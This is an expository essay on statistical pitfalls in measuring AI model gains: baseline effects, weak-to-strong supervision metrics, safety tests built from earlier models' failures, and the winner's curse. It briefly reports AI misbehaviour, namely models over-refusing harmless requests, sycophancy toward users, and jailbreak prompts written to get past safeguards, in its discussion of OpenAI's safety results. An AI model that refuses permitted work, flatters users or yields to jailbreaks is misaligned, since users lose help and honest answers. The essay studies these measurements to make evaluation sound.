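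In *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models to judge whether code has a security flaw. Qwen3-4B gained 27.5 to 41.5 points, while Llama 3.1 mostly stayed the same or got worse. But Qwen gave a verdict on only 36.9% of the cases before training, compared with over 91% afterwards. If abstentions count as wrong, tossing a coin on the extra 54% of cases would have added 27 points. Qwen also improved about equally on types of flaw that were in the training data and those that weren't. The paper concludes that Qwen mainly learned to answer rather than to recognise flaws.

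### Testing the claim that gains fall as baselines rise

*More with Less* (2026) claims that fine-tuning a model that interprets satellite and aerial images tended to produce larger gains where the base model scored lower. The rank correlation between gains and base scores was −0.56 across 12 benchmarks unlike the training data (p = 0.059) and −0.71 across broader groups of tasks (p = 0.088). Both correlations are negative, but neither is significant at the 5% level.

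Noise is unlikely to explain much of this. Two copies trained with different seeds scored almost the same on 25 benchmarks, so chance differences were small compared with the differences between benchmarks. A ceiling better explains the image captioning result, since the base model already scored about 0.88 on a measure of similarity to reference captions and fine-tuning brought no improvement.

At the other extreme, object detection started near zero and improved by up to 7.6 times. The model may have learned a new skill, or it may already have been finding the objects without reporting them in the expected form. Rescoring its outputs from before training with a more tolerant program would help to tell the two apart. Detection doesn't account for the whole pattern, since the relation became stronger when the researchers left it out (p = 0.003). The paper cautiously concludes that a model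 needs room to improve before a better mix of training data can help it.

Noise is harder to rule out in *Fine Flood Forecasts* (2025), where fine-tuning helped most in river basins with poor initial forecasts. The initial score explained 11.1% of the variance in improvement, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.33. If fine-tuning improved every basin equally, scores with a reliability of 0.78 would produce that correlation through noise alone. This calculation leaves out errors shared by both evaluations, such as those from an unusually difficult period of river data.

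There is good evidence that some low-scoring models really do gain a lot. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compares true and random rewards on checkpoints of the seven-billion-parameter model OLMo 2. A checkpoint from late in its first training scored only 2.5% on artificial arithmetic problems. True rewards raised this by an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards by 4.3. Noise can't produce a difference that large. The random-reward runs also control for changes that any reinforcement learning would cause, but not for learning the answer format, which true rewards can teach.

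A low baseline doesn't guarantee a large gain, however, because the model must already have some ability for training to build on. An early checkpoint of the same model gained only 0.4 points from true rewards. Hochlehnert and colleagues report that the SimpleRL-Zoo method raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's MATH500 score by 8.7 points from 3.3, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's by 13.3 points from 64.6.

### Giving every model the same preparation

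Better prompts reduce the problem, but no one can be sure of having found the best prompt for each model. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, instead fine-tune all models on the same task before comparing them. They use "training on the test task" to mean training on the kind of question in a benchmark, but not on its actual questions. They consider this legitimate, but it makes models hard to compare when some have had more of it than others.

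The study used 56 base models to estimate how much better newer models scored than older ones trained with the same amount of compute. Models trained after November 2023 were ahead by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved far more, and the remaining differences between the two groups were small and not statistically significant.

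Alone, these gains would look like another case of weak models benefiting most. To test whether unequal practice could explain newer models' lead, the researchers took only older models and fine-tuned one copy of each on the task. The fine-tuned copies outperformed the unmodified models by slightly more than newer models had outperformed older ones. Training both groups further on the task removed this gap.

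Models originally trained with more computing power still scored higher after this much fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning did not make all the models alike. The method requires a lot of training, though, and suitable examples may be expensive or unavailable.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, which took 1,464 separately fine-tuned models. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well two benchmarks agreed on the ranking of models. Tau is the share of model pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which, if ties are ignored, means that two benchmarks agreed on an average of 88% of model pairs instead of 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

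Zhang and colleagues excluded six benchmarks because of problems during fine-tuning, such as too many models failing to improve, so the method may work less well on benchmarks in general. Agreement also doesn't prove that the new rankings are correct. The method measures what they call a model's *potential*, meaning how well it does after preparation for the task. This is useful to someone who plans to fine-tune a model anyway, but it doesn't show how well the model will work as delivered.

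To compare a model before and after training, developers would give both versions the same additional task training, then subtract the scores. The difference is the part of the gain that the additional training alone could not produce. The difference depends on which examples the developers choose. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026), one small model's MATH500 score varied by over 16% depending on the source of 1,000 training examples.

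Wang and Heckel therefore prepare models with reinforcement learning on the benchmark itself. They train the model first on one question with a known answer, then on the other questions without an answer key, using rewards based on majority voting. When they split MATH500 in half, scores were nearly the same on the questions used for training and on new ones, so memorising the questions is unlikely to explain the improvement.

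In published results, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B led the base model by 27 points on average. The lead nearly disappeared after this preparation, although versions trained on R1's solutions stayed ahead. Wang and Heckel suggest that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. But their preparation is reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, so it may itself improve reasoning. The result does show that many published recipes add little to what a short run with one labelled example can achieve.

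### When learning the format is a real gain

Whether a change in format counts as progress depends on how people will use the model. Learning to put answers in a box adds nothing if a person reads them, but it is a real improvement if software reads only the box and misses any answer outside it. Even then, the improvement isn't evidence of better knowledge of science.

The same applies to answering more reliably. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Is Not Realization*, followed 300 questions in each of four comparisons between base models and versions trained by reinforcement learning. Scores rose by 1.7 to 14.7 points, but only 41 to 50% of the improvement remained when both models were given the same prompt. The base models had solved every newly answered question at least once in 200 attempts. A model that solves a question once in 20 attempts on average is almost certain to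 meet that standard, but is of little help to someone who asks once. The paper therefore treats better reliability as meaningful progress, but not as proof that the model can solve new problems.

Learning one format can also make a model worse at using others. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards for boxed answers, then asked it to mark its answers with hash signs instead. Before training, 95% of its responses contained an answer in that form. After training, the share fell by 35 to 74 percentage points with four of the five training seeds and rose by 2.5 points with the fifth. In most runs, the model had learned to use boxes at the expense of following format instructions. A developer can check for this by requesting a format that the training did not reward and scoring the answers separately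 for correctness and for whether they follow the request.

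## Weak-to-strong training: the share of a performance gap recovered

Normalized gain divides by the distance to a perfect score, and a perfect score is known without measurement. In weak-to-strong training experiments, the maximum is instead the score of another trained model, which has its own measurement error.

### A weak model as teacher

Developers train assistants partly on people's judgements of their answers. This may stop working once models write things that people can't check, such as a million lines of complicated code. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the problem at OpenAI with a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman one. They measured three scores for each task:

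- The *weak score* is the score of a small model fine-tuned on right answers.
- The *result* is the score of a large model fine-tuned on the small model's answers to other questions, mistakes included.
- The *ceiling* is the score of the same large model when fine-tuned on right answers.

They combined these into the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (result − weak score)/(ceiling − weak score)

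If the teacher scores 60, and the large model (the student) scores 70 after training on the teacher's faulty answers and 80 after training on correct ones, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the faulty answers worked as well as correct ones.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had about ten million times the training compute of the smallest. The tasks were chess puzzles, 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, and predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Students nearly always beat their teachers. On the language tasks, PGR was often above 50% for the largest students, but on the preference task it was usually about 10%. Burns and colleagues then added a *confidence loss*, which encourages the student to keep its own prediction when it disagrees with the teacher. For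 the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

### How the errors in three scores combine

PGR is a normalized gain with the weak score as the baseline and a measured ceiling in place of 100%. Let *P* be the PGR and let the gap be the ceiling minus the weak score. One extra point on the result raises PGR by 1/gap. One extra point on the ceiling lowers it by P/gap, and one extra point on the weak score lowers it by (1 − P)/gap. For small errors, then,

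error in PGR ≈ [error in result − (1 − P) × error in weak score − P × error in ceiling]/gap

The three weights add up to zero, so an error that all three scores share cancels, as it does in a raw gain. The variances of independent errors add:

var(PGR) ≈ [var(result) + (1 − P)² var(weak score) + P² var(ceiling)]/gap²

If each score has a standard error of one point and the PGR is 0.5, the standard error of the PGR is √1.5/gap. That is 0.24 for a gap of five points and 0.06 for a gap of twenty. With the five-point gap, the 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.98, almost the whole range from no recovery to complete recovery.

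Noise in the weak score biases PGR downward, as it does normalized gain, while noise in the ceiling biases it upward. If the two errors are equally large, the biases cancel when the true PGR is 0.5.

Burns and colleagues give all three scores for an experiment with image classifiers. AlexNet, an early model that scored 56.6% on 10,000 test images, labelled pictures for two stronger models. The ResNet-50 student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 0.58. The ViT-B/8 student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 0.42. Each score has a binomial standard error of about half a point, so the formula gives standard errors of 0.08 for ResNet-50's PGR and 0.03 for ViT-B/8's. The difference of 0.16 is just under two standard errors if we treat the scores as independent. ResNet-50 may have recovered more of its gap, but ViT-B/8 was 3.5 points more accurate.

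A narrow gap can also make a small lead look large. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) trained a student on its own answers to questions it probably knew, and on the teacher's labels for the rest. The paper tested this method on SciQ, a set of science questions, with two teachers.

| Teacher | Gap, points | Lead over next-best method, accuracy | Lead over next-best method, PGR |
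|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 28.7 | 1.1 points | 3.8 points |
| Qwen-1.8B | 9.6 | 1.0 point | 10.4 points |

The lead in PGR is nearly three times as large with the stronger teacher, although the lead in accuracy is about the same. When two methods share a task, a teacher and a ceiling, the difference in PGR is the difference in accuracy divided by the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. Dividing by the gap scales the lead and its error by the same factor, so it adds no evidence that one method is better. The tables give no standard errors, but if the test had SciQ's standard 1,000 questions, an accuracy of 90.6% would have a standard error of 0.9 points, about as large as the lead.

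*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the variation between runs across three training seeds. With Pythia-1.4B as the teacher, the student's accuracy on SciQ was 0.775 ± 0.009 and its PGR was 0.421 ± 0.042. The error in PGR is the error in accuracy divided by 0.213, the gap between the weak score and the ceiling, which treats both of those scores as exact. If they varied between seeds as much as the student's accuracy did, the error in PGR would be about 0.052.

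The other task was to extract details such as hotel names from requests to a home assistant. The performance gaps were only 0.07 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. With OPT-1.3B as the teacher, the student scored 0.660 ± 0.059, which gave a PGR of −0.066 ± 0.715. This student's scores varied unusually widely between seeds, but even with another teacher, a standard deviation of 0.022 in the score corresponded to 0.322 in PGR.

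### Averaging over tasks

Researchers usually want one figure for several tasks. They can average the tasks' PGRs, or average the scores first and calculate PGR once. The second approach weights each task by its gap, as it does for normalized gain. The table compares two invented training methods on three tasks, one of which has a gap of a single point.

| Task | Weak score | Ceiling | Method A | PGR of A | Method B | PGR of B |
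|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 80 | 74 | 0.70 | 70 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 50 | 70 | 64 | 0.70 | 60 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 70 | 71 | 70 | 0.00 | 71 | 1.00 |
| Mean of the PGRs | | | | 0.47 | | 0.67 |
| PGR of the mean scores | | | | 0.68 | | 0.51 |

B has the higher mean PGR because its one-point lead on task 3 outweighs A's four-point leads on the other two tasks. Each score has a standard error of one point, so B's lead on task 3 could easily be luck.

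The same reversal occurs in published results. Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, asked the teacher several versions of each question and kept the half of the questions it answered most consistently. They trained one student on all the answers to those questions and another on a sample the same size as the ordinary weak-to-strong training set. The table shows their results with Llama2-7B teaching Llama2-13B, with scores in percent.

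| Task | Weak score | Ceiling | All answers | PGR | Sample | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 80.1 | 85.5 | 82.7 | 0.485 | 80.0 | −0.011 |
| MMLU | 40.4 | 50.9 | 50.0 | 0.913 | 44.6 | 0.398 |
| ETHICS (moral judgements) | 79.0 | 84.2 | 76.5 | −0.476 | 81.3 | 0.440 |
| GSM8K | 5.8 | 7.4 | 6.2 | 0.239 | 6.5 | 0.434 |

The mean PGR is 0.29 for all answers and 0.32 for the sample, so the sample seems slightly better. PGR calculated from the mean scores is 0.44 for all answers and 0.31 for the sample. GSM8K accounts for much of the disagreement. The two students' accuracies on GSM8K differ by only 0.3 points, but the performance gap is only 1.6 points, so their PGRs differ by almost 0.2.

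The PGR of the mean scores is less sensitive to noise, but it weights each task by the size of its gap. MMLU makes up 46% of the total gap in this comparison, so it gets 46% of the weight. Weighting the tasks equally requires enough test questions to measure the small gaps precisely.

### Medians and dropped tasks

Burns and colleagues report the median PGR over their 22 language tasks, which a single extreme value can't move far. But the median would stay the same however far PGR fell on the ten worst tasks. They do say that the confidence loss lowered performance in some settings, and they plot accuracy for each task separately. They also plot median accuracies, but readers can't calculate the median PGR from these, because the task in the middle may differ for each quantity.

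Taking the median doesn't remove the effect of noise when gaps are small. Suppose the teacher, student and ceiling model are equally good at a task, and their scores differ only by luck. Swapping the teacher's and ceiling model's scores changes a PGR of P into 1 − P. If those two scores have the same error distribution, both orders are equally likely, so PGR is as likely to be above 0.5 as below it. The median over many such tasks would be about 0.5, even though there was no gap to recover.

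Noise therefore pulls the median towards 0.5 as gaps shrink. It is unlikely to explain the rise from 25% to nearly 80%, because the smallest teacher and the largest student should have some of the widest gaps. It is more of a concern for the finding that PGR on language tasks rises with teacher size, since larger teachers leave narrower gaps.

Burns and colleagues did report mean PGR in another experiment, where they added the teacher's answer to every question so that the student could easily copy it. With ordinary training, mean PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 ± 0.003. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046 ± 0.108. Both falls are large, but if the ± figures are standard errors, the mean with the confidence loss is too uncertain to show whether that loss still helped.

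Analysts could instead drop tasks whose gaps fall below a cut-off. In Guo and Yang's comparison, dropping GSM8K changes the mean PGR to 0.31 for all answers and 0.28 for the sample. This reverses their order, so an analyst who set the cut-off after seeing the results could choose which one scored higher.

A cut-off fixed in advance can still introduce bias, because a task is more likely to pass when noise lowers its weak score or raises its ceiling. Suppose many tasks have a true gap of exactly five points, each score has a standard error of one point, and the analyst keeps only tasks whose measured gap is above five. On those tasks, the weak score is on average 0.56 points too low and the ceiling 0.56 points too high. A student as good as its teacher would then seem to recover about 8% of the gap. Measuring the gap once to choose the tasks and again to calculate PGR removes this bias, for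 the same reason that a second baseline does.

Dropping tasks with small gaps also changes what the average measures. For a given student, the gap is small when the teacher is already nearly as good as the ceiling, so the average no longer covers good teachers.

### When the teacher beats the ceiling

With Mistral-7B as the teacher and Llama3-8B as the student, Guo and Yang measured a weak score of 89.4% on HellaSwag and a ceiling of 89.1%. The formula would give a PGR of −2 to their best student, which scored 90.0%, and +9.3 to a student trained in the ordinary way, which scored 86.6%. Guo and Yang therefore mark PGR as invalid whenever the weak score is above the ceiling.

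That rule sets a cut-off at zero, so it doesn't exclude small positive gaps. If the ceiling had been 0.6 points higher, at 89.7%, the ordinary student's PGR would have been a valid −9.3. On GSM8K, the same pair of models had a positive gap of one point, and the table includes a PGR of −2.43 for a student 2.4 points below its teacher. When a true gap is one point and each score has a standard error of one point, the measured gap is negative about 24% of the time, so noise can determine whether a task counts as valid.

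The ceiling isn't always an upper limit either. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) found that students trained partly to avoid their teacher's mistakes beat the ceiling on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. The ceiling model was trained on correct solutions, but with a different method. PGR can exceed 1 in such cases, and the excess may be a real effect of the students' training method.

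Yang and colleagues plot each accuracy between the weak score and the ceiling instead of relying on a ratio, so readers can see how wide the gap is and judge small differences more easily. In one experiment, a student scored 10.0% on 500 MATH problems and its teacher scored 11.6%. They take this as evidence that ordinary weak-to-strong training is inadequate for hard reasoning. The difference is eight problems, or 1.6 points, with a standard error of about 2 points if the scores are independent.

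### Students with the same accuracy and different PGRs

PGR also depends on which teacher the student is compared with. Cui and colleagues trained one student on TinyLlama's labels and another on the labels of five teachers. Both had an accuracy of 0.832, but the first had a PGR of 0.603 and the second had a PGR of 0.641. The second student's PGR was an average of its PGRs against each of the five teachers. Most of the other teachers were weaker than TinyLlama, so the same accuracy closed a larger share of the gap.

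More training data can improve the student while lowering its PGR. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, where they trained models to estimate people's ages from photographs. As the teacher got more examples with known ages, the student's error fell, but the teacher and the ceiling model improved too. If the teacher's error falls from 10 to 5, the student's from 6 to 4 and the ceiling model's from 2 to 1, the student's error is a third lower, but PGR drops from 0.5 to 0.25.

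Adding random errors to the training labels, by contrast, raised PGR. In Dong and colleagues' theory, the student copies the teacher's random errors where the two models rely on the same features of the data, and averages out much of the rest. Noisier labels give the student more errors to average out. PGR can therefore rise because the teacher is worse as well as because the training method is better.

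PGR also does not measure how much the training changed the student, because its baseline is the teacher's score. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student that scores 60% before training, learns from a teacher that scores 70%, and ends at 75%. The student gained 15 points, but only the five above the teacher's score count towards PGR.

The opposite error is more serious. If the student starts at 80% and the teacher's labels pull it down to 75%, PGR is still positive as long as the ceiling is above 70%. In Burns and colleagues' experiments with chess puzzles, some large models similarly did worse after learning from a much weaker teacher than with no fine-tuning. Scoring the student before training as well would reveal such losses.

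On the hardest tasks, it may be impossible to measure the ceiling, because training a model to set it requires correct answers. Yang and colleagues had 6,020 training questions without answers from OlympicArena, a set of very difficult problems, and 313 test questions with answers. The teacher, Llama3-8B-Instruct, got 11.8% of the test questions right, and the student, the larger Llama3-70B, got 15.7% after their full training method. The student beat its teacher by 3.8 points, with a standard error of about 2.7 if the scores are independent. Before training, the student scored 8.6% with four of the teacher's solutions in its prompt as examples. It therefore gained 7.0 points, with a standard error of about 2.6, though some of that gain may come from learning how to present its answers.

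## Safety tests built from earlier models' failures

Recent models often score close to the maximum on safety tests. Developers can make a harder test by collecting prompts that earlier models handled badly. But those models failed partly by chance, and a new model may fail on different prompts.

### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

OpenAI publishes a *system card* with each major model, describing its risks and the results of its safety tests. The company's standard safety test contained requests for content that its policies forbid, such as hateful text or advice on committing crimes. By the time of the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), recent models passed this test almost perfectly, and the company wrote that the test no longer gave a useful signal of small changes in safety. OpenAI planned to instead publish results from its Production Benchmarks, a set of harder conversations that resemble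 real ones, cover several languages and typically have several rounds of messages and replies.

OpenAI wrote in its December 2025 card for GPT-5.2 that it had built the set around cases in which its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses." OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) repeats this description. The score is the share of conversations in which the model's output doesn't break OpenAI's policies. OpenAI called the score "not_unsafe" in earlier cards. The September card uses the name "safe completion rate" and also counts forbidden actions. OpenAI tests the model without the filters it has in ChatGPT.

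OpenAI warns that error rates on the set do not represent ordinary traffic. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), GPT-5.5 failed 17.8% of the harassment conversations in the set. From a sample of ordinary conversations, OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of the model's replies would break the same policy, about one three-hundredth of the failure rate on the set.

The table gives percentage scores from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for the August updates to that model. Sol is the larger of the two new models, and both ran at their lowest reasoning settings.

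| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August | GPT-5.6 Luna, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 90.1 | 91.3 | 96.7 | 95.9 | 95.7 |
| Nonviolent crime | 93.4 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Extremism | 94.3 | 92.5 | 94.3 | 90.6 | 92.5 |
| Hate | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 98.2 | 96.5 |
| Self-harm | 84.6 | 84.4 | 93.7 | 93.4 | 93.2 |
| Gore | 81.2 | 60.4 | 82.7 | 76.5 | 86.5 |
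| Sexual content | 88.8 | 83.6 | 97.0 | 91.4 | 97.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 87.2 | 82.9 | 93.9 | 92.2 | 96.6 |

Sol scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant in five of the eight categories, but higher than the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant in only two. OpenAI found that Sol differed significantly from the June version only on gore and sexual content, where it did worse.

Some categories seem small. Every extremism score in the table is a multiple of 1/53, which suggests a test of 53 conversations. Sol's fall from 94.3% to 90.6% would then be a difference of two conversations. The refusal test that gave three different results for the same self-trained models had about as few prompts as this test seems to have.

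### Two ways a new model can look safer

Suppose developers send each of 10,000 prompts to a model once. On 9,000 of them, the model has a 2% chance of giving an unsafe reply. On the other 1,000, its weak spots, the chance is 50%. The model fails on about 180 prompts of the first kind and about 500 of the second, and the developers make these roughly 680 failures into a new safety test.

The old model's failure rate on this test is 100%, because the developers kept only the prompts it had failed. If the same model answers those prompts again, it fails about 4 of the 180 and 250 of the 500, so its failure rate falls to 37% because of regression to the mean.

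Now suppose we test a different model that is equally safe over the original 10,000 prompts, failing 6.8% of them on average, but has weak spots unrelated to the old model's. The 680 prompts are no harder for this model than any others, so it fails only about 46 of them, or 6.8%. It looks more than five times safer than the old model, even going by the old model's second result of 37%.

Retesting the first model therefore removes the effect of failures that happened by chance, but not the effect of choosing prompts that the model tends to fail. If the developers had built the test from the second model's failures, the first model would have looked five times safer instead.

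The size of the second effect depends on how much the two models' weak spots overlap. Let *p* be the old model's failure rate on a prompt and *q* the new model's. A prompt with a higher *p* is more likely to enter the set, and the expected failure rates on the set are

old model, tested again = mean of p + Var(p)/mean of p

new model = mean of q + Cov(p, q)/mean of p

In the example, the mean of *p* is 0.068 and its variance is 0.0207, so the earlier model fails 37% of the test (0.068 + 0.305). If the two models' weak spots are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the new model fails at its ordinary rate of 6.8%. If their weak spots were exactly the same, the covariance would equal the variance and both would fail 37%. With a correlation of 0.5 and equally varied failure rates, the new model would fail 22% and look 1.7 times safer. A model trained from its predecessor probably shares many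 of its weak spots, so we should usually expect less than the fivefold difference.

However, training on the failures can make the difference larger. Suppose the new model never fails on the old weak spots but now fails 7.6% of the other 9,000 prompts. Its overall failure rate is still 6.8%, but it fails only 2% of the test set because most of its failures are now on prompts that the test leaves out.

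Making the answers less random wouldn't solve this. If the old model always failed the same 680 prompts and no others, it would fail 100% of them again when retested. An equally safe model whose failures were unrelated would still fail 6.8% of them, so the entire difference would come from the choice of prompts.

### What the published scores can tell us

In describing the Production Benchmarks, OpenAI does not say which models' failures it used, how many replies it collected per conversation, or what share of the set consists of failures, so we can't calculate the size of either effect.

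The scores rule out the possibility that the models in the table were scored only on their own original failing replies. A model scored that way would get 0%, but GPT-5.3 Instant got at least 81% in every category. Either few of its failures went into the set, or OpenAI scored it on new replies.

The effect of unrelated weak spots also depends on which models produced the failures. If those models are all older than the ones in the table, no model in the table is disadvantaged by having supplied prompts. Later models might still gain a little as inherited weak spots disappear. If OpenAI later added failures by GPT-5.5, that model would be at a disadvantage against its successors.

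Scores for the reasoning models don't rise steadily either. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), Sol did better than GPT-5.1 in four categories and worse in the other four. Building tests from older models' failures would tend to favour Sol in all eight, so it hasn't produced a general improvement here, though it could be hiding a decline.

It is less clear whether OpenAI retests its old models. It writes that their scores come from the latest versions of those models, but in the eight categories that appear in both the April and July cards, all 24 scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 match to three decimal places. Replies normally vary between runs, so OpenAI probably copied these scores from one card to the next. It probably retested GPT-5.5, because seven of its eight scores changed.

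The new baseline can reverse a comparison. On self-harm, GPT-5.5 scored 95.9% in April and 91.7% in July, while Sol scored 94.5%. Sol is therefore 2.8 points above GPT-5.5's July score but 1.4 points below its April score. OpenAI advises against comparing scores from different cards because its policies, graders and data change. Copying old scores into a new table can create the same problem within one card.

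The largest apparent improvement, in hate, is especially doubtful. In July, GPT-5.1's score was 80.8% and Sol's was 98.2%. But in April, OpenAI had traced a low hate score for GPT-5.5 to requests to translate forbidden content. Translating such text doesn't violate the company's policies. By July, OpenAI had merged hate with harassment and GPT-5.5's score had risen from 86.8% to 100%, but the three older models still had their April hate scores. The older models may have answered different conversations from the newer ones, or lost points for translations that no longer count against newer models.

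A test set built from failures also contains a higher share of grading errors than the original sample. Suppose the grader always marks safe replies to 100 of the 10,000 prompts as unsafe. These prompts are 1% of the original sample but about 13% of the failures. If the developers later correct the grader, models tested afterwards will look safer relative to those tested before, so the developers should also regrade the old replies with the corrected grader.

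### Gains that also appear in ordinary conversations

Results on factual errors are better evidence of real improvement, because OpenAI tested models on both selected failures and more ordinary conversations. The August card includes one set of conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors, and another that represents fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI reports that Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on both sets, and Luna roughly 30% fewer. If selection had caused most of the improvement, we would expect a much larger drop in errors on the flagged conversations.

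OpenAI found similar agreement when it tested GPT-5 for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. On a fixed set of messages that could provoke a bad reply, GPT-5's faster version scored 64% lower for sycophancy than GPT-4o. In early tests with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

Failure-based tests can also make a new model look worse than it is in use. OpenAI built its simulated self-harm conversations around earlier models' poor replies too. Sol scored 90.1% on them in August, significantly below the June model's 96.7%, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies about self-harm in its online experiments. It said it would investigate the discrepancy. Perhaps the simulated users push harder than real ones, or the online experiments were too small to detect a rare problem.

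### Jailbreaks written for earlier models

The September card describes a test that targets older models even more directly. It uses a fixed set of *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. OpenAI used attacker models to write them, with the goal of getting past GPT models' safeguards. On high-risk biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused to give unsafe help in 5.8% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 97.3%. OpenAI says the older models' low scores are expected because the prompts were written to defeat such models.

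The difference of more than 91 points therefore doesn't measure how much better Astra resists attacks in general, because new attacks written for Astra might succeed more often. OpenAI also ran a test in which attackers could adapt their approach to each model's answers, which gives a new model less of an advantage. Astra did better than earlier models there too, so at least some of the improvement is probably real.

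A model may also score high because it refuses too much. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, refused 73.8% of the high-risk biology attacks, but OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher jailbreak scores may reflect a tendency to refuse harmless requests too. The company therefore plots safety against helpfulness on legitimate requests.

### Why developers still need failure-based sets

Harmful replies are so rare in ordinary traffic that detecting a change in their rate takes a very large sample. Suppose a new model halves GPT-5.5's rate of harassment, from 0.056% to 0.028%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% significance level, developers would need about 84,000 replies from each model. They would need only about 225 from each to detect a halving of failures on the Production Benchmarks, from 17.8% to 8.9%.

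A set of known failures is also the right test for whether those failures have stopped. A company that has seen its model encourage self-harm in a certain kind of conversation should keep testing that kind, however rare it is. The company still needs to retest the old model to get a fair baseline. Comparing the new model with that baseline then measures progress on known problems, and developers can look for new problems separately.

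### How to make the comparison fairer

The most direct remedy is to test both models on a random sample of traffic. For the July card, OpenAI used a method it calls *deployment simulation*. It sampled past conversations with GPT-5.5 from users who let the company use their data, removed the final reply from each, had Sol write a new one, and used software to label the harmful replies. OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 write new final replies and compared them with Sol's, so that errors in the simulation would affect both models.

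OpenAI checked the method by comparing GPT-5.5's rewritten replies with its original ones. The estimated rates of harm in the two sets typically differed by a factor of 1.2. The simulation predicted about as many violations overall for Sol as for GPT-5.5, but it predicted more forbidden sexual content (0.07% of replies, up from 0.05%) and fewer bad replies about mental health (0.02%, down from 0.03%).

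On the Production Benchmarks, Sol's score for sexual content instead rose slightly, from GPT-5.5's 94.4% to 94.8%. This doesn't prove that selection hid a decline, because the 0.4-point rise could easily be noise, and OpenAI counted changes in the simulation as significant at the 10% level without correcting for the number of categories. Still, developers with only the failure-based set would have had no reason to look for a decline.

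The simulated conversations also depend on the old model, because GPT-5.5 wrote all the earlier replies in them. Sol's replies might have led some users in other directions. Monitoring a sample of conversations after release would include these cases, but it could detect problems only after users had encountered them.

Another remedy is to build the set from the failures of several models, including the new one. If half the prompts come from each model's failures in the earlier example, each model fails 37% of its own half and 6.8% of the other half when tested again. Both average 22%, so the two equally safe models get equal scores.

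Using every failure that a screening finds would be less fair than using an equal number from each model. Suppose the second model is half as likely to fail as the first, with a failure rate of 1% on most prompts and 25% on its weak spots. Screening 10,000 prompts would give 680 failures from the first model and 340 from the second. On all 1,020, the second model would look 3.2 times safer, because most of the prompts come from the first model's weak spots. With 340 from each model, it would correctly look twice as safe.

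Developers have to change the test set whenever they add a new model to the comparison, because a model that supplied none of the failures in the set would have an advantage over those that did. They must then run all the older models on the new set instead of copying their old scores.

Developers can also hold back a random half of the prompts before looking for failures. They use the first half to find the subjects on which the old model does badly, then test both models on every held-back prompt about those subjects. If the 1,000 weak spots in the example all concerned one subject, about 500 of them would be in the held-back half. The old model would fail 50% of these, its true rate, because chance failures in the first half would not affect the results in the second. But the new model would still fail only 6.8%, because the subjects were chosen from the old model's weaknesses. To remove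 that advantage, developers would also have to use the first half to find the new model's weak subjects.

Half the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak set are held back, meaning they come from an attacker that the company did not use to create training data. They test whether Astra learned to resist more than the attacks it trained on. The published scores combine both halves, but they still set a lower limit on Astra's resistance to the held-back prompts. Astra failed 2.7% of the high-risk biology prompts, so even if every failure was in the held-back half, it resisted 94.6% of the attacks in that half. Its resistance therefore extends to an unfamiliar attacker, although that attacker was also instructed to break earlier models.

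## Self-improvement loops that keep the highest score

Developers who let a model improve itself try several versions and keep the one that scores highest. Safety tests built from an old model's failures involve the opposite selection, because developers pick prompts for their low scores. The winning version's score tends to be too high, because most winners come first partly through ability and partly through luck. This upward error is called the *winner's curse*, after auctions for oil leases, where the highest bidder had often overestimated how much oil there was.

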